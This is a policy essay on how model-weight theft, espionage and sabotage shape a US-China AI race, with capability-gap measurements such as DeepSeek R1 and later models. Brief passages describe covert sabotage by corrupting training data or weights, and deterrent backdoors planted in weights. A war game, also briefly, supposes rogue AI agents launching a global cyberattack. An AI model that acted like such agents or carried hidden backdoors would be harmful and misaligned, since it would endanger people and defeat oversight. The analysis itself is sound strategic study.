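Spying also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded that the program ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success overall, since productivity rose despite the loss of some domestic research, and the gains were large compared with the operating budget.

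Theft can also narrow a gap by harming its victim. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of spying on US firms, about 80 percent of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years at the targeted firms, but did not fall this way at firms where the attempted theft failed. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained export market share in the affected industries, though they are less certain of their results for industries than for firms. If an AI developer reacted to theft by cutting its research, the laggard could gain ground even if it made poor use of what it stole.

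### Why complex weapons resist copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military technology has become much harder to imitate over the past century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. A country needs a very advanced industrial base to use a stolen design, and much of the knowledge required is tacit, meaning engineers learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down.

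Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares two attempts to copy a rival. Imperial Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, despite several unfavorable conditions. Japan had a similar success. Its navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter between 1991 and 2018, although it gained more than most countries from globalization and used cyber espionage more than any other. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes the Gillis' account of Chinese hacking in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and agrees that stolen blueprints would hardly let a rival build an equally advanced aircraft.

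Robert Farley questioned how widely this argument applies. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he accepted it for the most advanced weapons but noted that many important technologies, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. A rival can threaten the airfields that F-22s use without having an F-22 of its own. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

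China's own abilities could also improve. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, stated that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle for China, but its applied research was not yet good enough to build most modern weapons. The think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might eventually match American military technology. The Gillis' evidence ends in 2018, so it cannot show whether complexity stopped China from catching up or only delayed it.

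### How copying a model differs from copying a machine

Some scholars the Gillis criticize expected software to spread faster than earlier military technology, because a country can use it without a huge industrial base. The Gillis' examples do not really contradict this for AI models. The F-35's 5.6 million lines of code are useful only inside an aircraft that the thief must also build. Model weights are closer to a finished product, since an exact copy performs as well as the original.

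In an essay for War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Training a frontier model also takes a lot of tacit skill, but much of the benefit of that skill ends up in the model's weights, a file that a thief can copy. A laggard can test stolen weights by running them. Unpublished training methods are more like Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb, because a laggard may spend months of research and scarce computing power on a stolen method before finding that the leader had already abandoned it.

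The laggard would still need chips and engineers to run the model, much as the Soviet Union needed plutonium. Its armed forces and companies would also have to reorganize their work to get much benefit from it. The model would become outdated as the leader trained better ones, so a laggard without strong researchers of its own would have to keep stealing.

Relying on repeated theft could create a motive for war. If theft had displaced the laggard's own research, as it seems to have done in East Germany, better security at the leader's laboratories could leave the laggard with no quick way to catch up. It would then face the kind of sudden loss of power that leads to war in Fearon's model.

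## Arguments and war games about theft and attack in an AI race

If better security can push a lagging state toward war, a leader has to consider how tightly to guard its models. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma for the United States. Rivals may keep pace with an American superintelligence project if they can spy on it, but the project may provoke them to intervene by force if they can't. By racing, the United States would then either lose its lead or risk war with a nuclear power.

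### The espionage dilemma

The dilemma rests on two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman take these premises, without defending them, from Americans who want to win a race to superintelligence, and try to show that the same premises make the race dangerous. Rejecting the first premise avoids the dilemma but also removes the main reason for racing.

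For a rival that cannot steal the system, full-scale nuclear retaliation by the United States would threaten its survival about as much as American dominance would, so it would attack only if it thought it could keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think it might believe this, because it could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and the United States would have its own reasons to avoid a nuclear exchange. The rival would have to attack before the system was finished, because it could not deter a finished superintelligence that gave the United States a decisive advantage.

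Measures against theft can also make an attack easier. A project could disconnect its computers from outside networks and keep its researchers under close surveillance. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be expensive and to discourage talented people from joining. These measures would probably also concentrate the work in very few places, which a rival could destroy in a single attack. Even with them in place, a researcher might leak secrets because of a bribe, a threat or political conviction.

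Katzke and Futerman describe three ways in which the United States could develop superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not have recognized the importance of superintelligence. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- It might hide its progress. This would be difficult, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
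- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race that it would rather compete than attack. This would require a very close race, in which neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

The third possibility is the closest to the idea that catching up prevents an attack. Peace of this kind could have a drawback, though, because a laggard close enough to feel safe could also overtake a leader that pauses to test its system.

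### Cases the dilemma leaves out

The dilemma treats successful theft as the same thing as keeping pace. But a rival can steal a model and still fall behind, or keep pace without a successful theft, so there are four cases instead of two.

| | The laggard can close most of the gap | The laggard stays far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **It can steal the model** | Theft keeps it roughly level | It lacks the chips to use the model fully, or gets it too late, so it still has a motive to attack |
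| **It cannot steal the model** | It follows through published research, distillation or its own work | It has the strongest motive to attack, but may fear retaliation or be unable to do enough damage |

Katzke and Futerman's two outcomes are the top left and bottom right cells. The top right cell may be the most dangerous one to omit, because a leader could assume that a rival with access to its weights had no reason to attack. But a laggard with a stolen model and few chips might feel nearly as threatened as one with no model.

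The bottom left cell is less likely if their first premise is correct, because that premise requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave rivals little time to catch up through independent work. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the American lead growing well before it became decisive, and could steal or intervene early.

Even in the bottom right cell, war does not necessarily follow. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Cyberattacks don't require missiles, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether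 such attacks could stop a rival's program.

The dilemma is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction. Cutting off theft creates a real danger, but its size depends on what else the laggard can copy and whether an attack would work.

### Whether a laggard could steal superintelligence itself

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney draw a more reassuring conclusion from the possibility of theft. They point out that China might stay competitive by stealing a superintelligent model, even if its own AI industry could not keep up.

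Wildeford and Delaney largely agree with Katzke and Futerman about the effects of theft. Katzke and Futerman stress that it would waste the leader's effort, while Wildeford and Delaney stress that it would make a wide gap in power less likely. A leader might spend hundreds of billions of dollars to build a system that its rival soon copied, and the copying might make the two countries less likely to fight.

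The reassurance lasts only while theft remains possible. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that advances in AI-enabled cyberattack and cyberdefense could change how hard theft is. A leader with a very capable model could use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own security. Theft might then become much harder just as the gap between the leader and its rivals began to widen quickly.

Delaney reviews arguments for and against the idea that threats of sabotage will restrain a race to superintelligence, and gives a probability for each step:

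1. He puts the chance at about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, his estimate for attacks that cause a delay of at least six months is the 60 percent mentioned earlier.
3. If both of these happen, he puts the chance at about 60 percent that the United States will back down.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence. The first two alone imply about a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a substantial delay.

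The prospect of fast following or theft affects the second step. If it halved his 60 percent estimate, the chance of such attacks would fall to 21 percent and that of the whole sequence to about 13 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, so the exact figures matter less than which step the prospect of catching up affects. China could fully believe that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be disastrous and still not attack, because it expected to steal the system before the monopoly did any damage.

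### Spying as preparation for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat espionage as the first step toward an attack rather than a substitute for one. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage will discourage states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

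An intelligence agency would first find out what the rival was building and where. It could then use insiders or hackers to spoil training data, alter weights or quietly make the training process less effective. If this failed, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centers, then to missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI. At each stage, the attacker must learn something new about the project.

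Hendrycks and his co-authors place ordinary spying, such as reading an AI company's messages or breaking into employees' devices, on the lowest rung of this ladder. They put the theft of model weights one rung higher, alongside covert attacks on training runs. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that weight theft is itself a kind of attack because it reduces the gap between the two states. Theft does this by helping the laggard catch up rather than by slowing the leader, as sabotage does.

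This classification matters for the claim that theft is safer than attacking. If the leader's government regards the theft of its best model as sabotage, it may retaliate as it would against sabotage. The leader might also be unable to tell what an intruder intended. An intruder on the servers that hold a model might copy the weights, corrupt them, or map the network for a later attack, and all three could look similar when the leader first discovers the intrusion.

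But a spy cannot always make full use of both theft and sabotage. A laggard that corrupts the leader's training run damages the model it might otherwise have stolen. Visible sabotage would also prompt the leader to search its systems and close the opening the laggard was using. A laggard that expects to steal several more models therefore has a reason to leave the leader's work alone. It loses that reason once it expects to lose access anyway, so tighter security could lead it to switch from theft to sabotage.

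The leader might also try to make stolen models less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they had put backdoors (secret weaknesses that would expose anyone using a stolen copy) in their weights. This might work even as a bluff. A laggard that could not rule out a backdoor would hesitate to let the model run its armed forces or write its security software, so having stolen it would be less reassuring. Delaney describes the reverse tactic, in which China claims to have planted malicious code in American training runs so that the United States cannot trust its own models.

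Spying can also prevent an attack by showing that there is nothing worth attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that rivals do not have to depend on espionage alone. They also describe an idea they call speculative, in which AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its code. Inspections might reassure a laggard that the leader was not about to finish a decisive system, but they would not improve the laggard's own AI.

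### Why preventive war is unlikely but possible

Burdette and Demelash consider when governments would accept the risks of a preventive war over AGI. Clark quotes them as finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for whoever develops AGI first. Leaders have less reason to expect those benefits to last if others could catch up.

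Among the framework's four variables, copying may have the least effect on the perceived inevitability of conflict. That perception includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, as well as the fear of an armed attack. A laggard that expects to be only slightly weaker might still anticipate such demands if it already regards the leader as an enemy. Closing the gap would make it better able to refuse them, without making the two governments trust each other.

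In the most dangerous case that Burdette and Demelash describe, leaders would have to believe both that AGI was about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war that was just as destructive. Many governments might hold one of these beliefs, but far fewer would hold both, which helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash judge the overall probability of war to be low.

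This judgment and Delaney's estimates could both be right, because they concern different events. Burdette and Demelash assess the chance of preventive war, while Delaney counts any attacks that delay the United States by at least six months and considers cyberattacks the most likely kind. A state could carry out a damaging campaign of hacking and covert sabotage without starting a war. If both assessments are right, the main effect of cheap copying would be to discourage sabotage, because the risks of escalation already deter most larger attacks.

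The bargaining models help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider a war to preserve an AGI monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one, but what each side knows about the technology probably matters too. A laggard considering a war to prevent a monopoly has to guess whether the leader's unfinished system will work, while a leader that already has AGI can see what it does and may be able to use it in the war.

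This makes the period just after a successful theft especially dangerous for a laggard, because the leader may discover the theft before the laggard has made much use of the weights. If the laggard has few advanced chips, the leader has less need to hurry and could try to restrict the laggard's chip supply further. If the laggard has many, the leader may think it has only a short time left to preserve its monopoly by force.

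Burdette and Demelash suggest making preventive attacks harder by spreading AI development across many protected data centers, with enough spare capacity to survive the loss of some. This is nearly the opposite of the concentration that Katzke and Futerman expect from strict security. Each additional site that holds the weights must also be guarded against theft, so a leader may have to choose between reducing the risk of attack and reducing the risk of theft.

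Clark also argues from their findings that informing policymakers about how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, because the risk is highest when leaders believe AI will give one side a decisive advantage. A briefing that persuades a government to protect its model weights might also persuade that government or its rival that AI is worth fighting over.

### How tightly to guard the weights

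The first reason for strong security is the threat from people other than the rival government. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards and adapt it for harm. If the weights become public, nobody can recall them, and terrorists might then use a model that could help design a biological weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore consider the public release of such a model potentially much worse than its theft by another superpower.

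A secure lead also gives the leader room to be cautious. A developer that is 12 months ahead could spend 6 of them testing its system and still release it first. But if a rival could steal the finished weights at any time, it could deploy the same model while the tests were still under way. The leader would have to choose between releasing a system it did not fully understand and letting a less careful rival release it.

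But strong security makes winning the race more valuable. Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to show how this might affect the decision to race. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to do what it expects its rival to do.

If a state's rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better when q is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. If good security lets a state that races alone keep the benefits for itself, so that it gets 8 instead of 2, q must be greater than 1/3. If it gets more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. The payoffs are arbitrary, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. Theft makes restraint easier to sustain because it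 reduces what a state can keep if it races alone.

The possibility of theft also affects how a leader should estimate the danger of holding back. In another of their examples, the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. But some of China's apparent progress might depend on stolen American research. If the chance of China building one fell to 5 percent without an American project to steal from, holding back would be safer.

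Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend enough protection to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish a model, but not the most capable governments. They argue that stopping those governments could take years of extreme effort, and that the United States would lose many of the people who build its models. They estimate that at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also expect that moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would make sabotage more likely without reliably preventing theft.

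Under this compromise, a leader that tolerates theft by a rival state relies on that state to keep the stolen weights from spreading further. If the state's security is poor, a terrorist group might steal the model from it, or one of its officials might sell a copy.

Delaney shows that the preferred level of security depends on which danger an analyst considers worse. He lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for those who favor mutual threats of sabotage over an American race. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and interfere with them through cyberattacks, which would make missile strikes less likely. For those who favor an American race, he suggests hardening data centers, threatening severe retaliation, and trying to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy in which the United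 States also hides how far it has progressed. They call it risky but note that it leaves a decisive American victory possible.

The timing of security improvements may matter as much as their final level. If a leader secures its weights early, while the two countries are close, its rival loses relatively little and has time to strengthen its own research. Securing them just as AI begins to speed up AI research would remove the rival's access when it was most valuable.

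### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also share some of the knowledge its rival would otherwise have to steal. The political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have modeled a bargain in which the laggard agrees to hold back in return. The bargain gives the laggard some of the technology's benefits and the leader more time to develop it carefully.

The size of the gap matters because the leader cannot take back knowledge it has shared, so a laggard that breaks the agreement resumes the race from a better position. In a separate example with invented numbers, the laggard will hold back only if it receives knowledge that would otherwise take it 4 months to develop, and the leader will share only if it would still be 6 months ahead after a betrayal. The bargain then requires a lead of at least 10 months. With a lead of 7 months, sharing would leave the leader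 only 3 months ahead, so it would refuse.

A very long lead can also rule out a bargain. If the leader thinks that a laggard more than 24 months behind can neither overtake it nor seriously interfere, it has no reason to offer anything in return for restraint. The bargain in this example is therefore possible only for leads between 10 and 24 months. If the laggard could launch a damaging attack, the upper limit would be higher, because even a leader that far ahead would gain by reassuring the laggard.

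The possibility of theft changes these limits. A laggard that can already steal 4 months' worth of research will not hold back in exchange for the same research. The leader would have to offer more, or include something harder to steal, such as access to chips. Better security could therefore help the leader negotiate, as long as the leader offers a deal instead of just extending its lead.

### What players did in war games

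War games let analysts watch people make these choices under pressure. They can reveal options that a formal model leaves out and show how players justify their decisions. They are much less useful for estimating how often real governments would attack, because the designers decide how powerful AI is in the game and the players don't face the real consequences of a war.

A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describes a game about a race to "radically transformative AI". Katzke and Futerman cite it as evidence for the second half of their dilemma, reporting that players who had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict. "Regularly" could mean in a quarter of the games or in nearly all of them, so we can't compare the rate with Delaney's estimates.

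The explanation for these attacks is that states not allied with the leader could see its use of the new system as a threat to their existence, because no earlier treaty protected their autonomy. A laggard in this position is likely to feel justified in attacking. This is a form of the commitment problem, and it suggests that players were responding to what the leader might do with its system as well as to the gap. Copying would address the gap, while a treaty would be meant to limit what the leader could do with its system.

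RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises examine the American side. In one, participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They had to assess what the attack meant for the United States, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president. Participants needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. That problem also applies to theft and sabotage, although the scenario was not about a lagging state.

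If officials struggle to identify the source of an attack, a laggard may expect to get away with sabotage. The leader may also blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and methods of another state's hackers. A third country that wanted to set the United States and China against each other could exploit this. If China had recently stolen the leader's model weights, the leader might quickly blame China for the next intrusion too.

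*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another exercise in the series, called Two Moonshots. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined it. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual decision-making procedures.

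This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that expectations about first-mover advantages drive the risk of attack. It also suggests that officials looking at the same events could disagree about whether there was time to wait. Because the exercise asked for an American response, it cannot show whether a laggard would have stolen, negotiated or attacked. But a laggard's officials would similarly disagree about how long they had to catch up, and those who thought they had the least time would have the strongest reason to skip procedures that might slow a decision to attack.

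## Measurements of the AI capability gap, including DeepSeek in 2025

A laggard's officials can estimate how long catching up takes, because researchers regularly measure how far the leading AI models are ahead of the rest. The best-known case of catching up is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to matching OpenAI's newest kind of model within four months, apparently for less than 6 million dollars. The four-month figure is mostly accurate, but the dollar figure covers only part of the cost of catching up.

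### DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. R1 came four months after o1-preview and about one month after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with.

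DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The company published the method and test results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 matched o1 in mathematics and roughly matched it on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, but scored lower on Aider, another programming test. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists R1's scores as 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, 97.3 percent on a broader mathematics test and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions.

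R1 did less well on other tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model but had not fully caught up. Four months was still fast by earlier standards, since it had taken more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4.

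CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested R1 on longer tasks. R1 solved 25.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16.7 percent of those in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 44.6 and 35.5 percent. CAISI did not list o1's scores, so these results don't show how close R1 came to o1. But they suggest that the first R1 was much weaker at long tasks than at mathematics problems, and that DeepSeek fixed much of this weakness within four months.

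R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI was already preparing to replace that model. It had announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, although it didn't release the full o3 model until April 2025.

### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is the source of the well-known figure of 5.576 million dollars for training V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for the main stage of training. The company calculated the cost by assuming that an H800 rents for 2 dollars an hour.

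The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 operations per weight used, per token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used somewhat different assumptions and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It concluded that V3 fit the known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its cost.

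DeepSeek still used much less computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, for similar or worse performance. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total and o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

But 5.6 million dollars is the cost of one successful training run. It excludes earlier research, failed experiments, researchers' salaries and chip purchases. At an assumed 30,000 dollars each, 2,048 chips would cost about 61 million dollars, excluding buildings and electricity. Epoch AI finds that experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI companies. If DeepSeek had spent three times as much on experiments as on the final run, its total compute bill for V3 would have been about 22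 million dollars.

The figure also excludes the extra training that turned V3 into R1, although R1 was the model that caused the alarm. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in one day after many people concluded that China had caught up. Investors were comparing the cost of a single run with the entire budgets of American companies. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They thought this had changed by the summer of 2026, when newer Chinese models could do many of the programming tasks that customers pay American companies for.

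For a government trying to catch up, chip supply is a more serious constraint than price. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

### How to calculate a lag

Measuring a capability lag requires a single scale for comparing many different models. Most tests soon become too easy to separate the best models, so researchers have to link old tests to new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so they could compare models that never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines test results in a similar way.

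CAISI uses a simple version of this approach, borrowed from the statistics of school examinations. The odds that a model solves a task depend on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point advantage gave GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

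To turn scores into months, an analyst looks up when the leader first reached the follower's score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as:

**lag = D − T**

D is the follower's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) scored at least as well.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 in November. The formula counts from Gemini 3 Pro because GPT-5 scored slightly below K2.6, and this gives a lag of five months. But Google had probably passed 151.6 internally before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from GPT-5 would give a lag of more than eight months. The formula tends to understate the follower's lag because it always counts from the later of the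 two releases.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is from 148.4, a little worse than GPT-5, to 159.3, slightly better than its central estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Some errors probably affect all the models alike and cancel out in a comparison, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag may mean very little.

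### The gap from 2025 to late 2026

American companies have developed every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. It estimated a shorter lag for open-weight models, about three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the average lag had risen slightly in the first five months of 2026.

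Government testers have focused on particular models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
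| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
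| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's result was an improvement for the followers, because open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind on its hacking tests. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company's network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. That exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

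These comparisons mostly concern American models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, each model had to write software that exploits flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it in any.

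Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 had on average got less than halfway through. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for two weeks while outside security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By October Epoch AI considered GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking, but still put it 6 to 7 months behind. In September Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted measure of general ability.

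On that index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a journalist's projection made shortly after the index changed its methods. The older GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the version used in June, so the scale had evidently become harder.

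Chinese developers have stayed an estimated four to eight months behind the best released American models on most broad measures since 2025, so they have improved about as quickly as the leaders. The late-2026 figures point to a longer lag, but it is too early to know whether it will last.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably has the largest effect on the measured gap. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, while CAISI's suggested it was about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. In one of these, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of advanced high school math competition problems, both scored 96 percent, so that test could not distinguish them.

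CAISI's two general estimates also differ more than the models do. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4 Pro and scored only slightly higher on most of the tests they shared. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from that December. The spring evaluation of V4 Pro included a test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The results table for GLM-5.2 has no such test. The apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore be partly due to the difference in tests.

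Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on text that contains the questions. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The paper adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The wording of a prompt also affects scores. CAISI used instructions supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests because GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them.

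A small gap in scores can represent a long time in development. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reported that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind US models, the smallest difference on record. That might be a few weeks of progress on a test where scores are rising quickly, or many months on one where every good model is close to full marks.

Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping groups. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, but Meta's Llama was a leading one in 2024, and Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its best models private. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China also includes the early years, when the gap was as long as 14 months. For a state without strong developers of its own, the lag of open-weight models may be the more useful measure, because the state could download a Chinese model and, if it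 had the chips to run it, be a few months behind the United States without training anything.

None of these estimates fully covers unreleased models. A lag measured from release dates leaves out the time the leader spends testing a finished model or keeping it for its own researchers. For a model that matched o3, counting from OpenAI's announcement instead of the release would add four months to the lag. The follower may have unreleased models too, but a leader with a comfortable margin can delay a release with less risk. A rival that fears what the leader could do in secret would have to add an unknown number of months to every published figure.

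Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this partly to the shock of DeepSeek. In the bargaining models, a leader may attack to preserve its advantage, so overestimating the laggard's progress could be dangerous even if the gap is stable.

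### How methods spread between developers

Followers can stay within months of the leader because of algorithmic diffusion. Published papers are the most direct route. DeepSeek explained how it compressed the information V3 keeps in memory while reading a long text, and how it trained the model with less precise numbers to reduce computing. Any competitor could try both techniques. Releasing a model's weights shares even more, because other developers can run the model, study it and build on it. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to train smaller models.

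Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI cites researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute. Many move the other way because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

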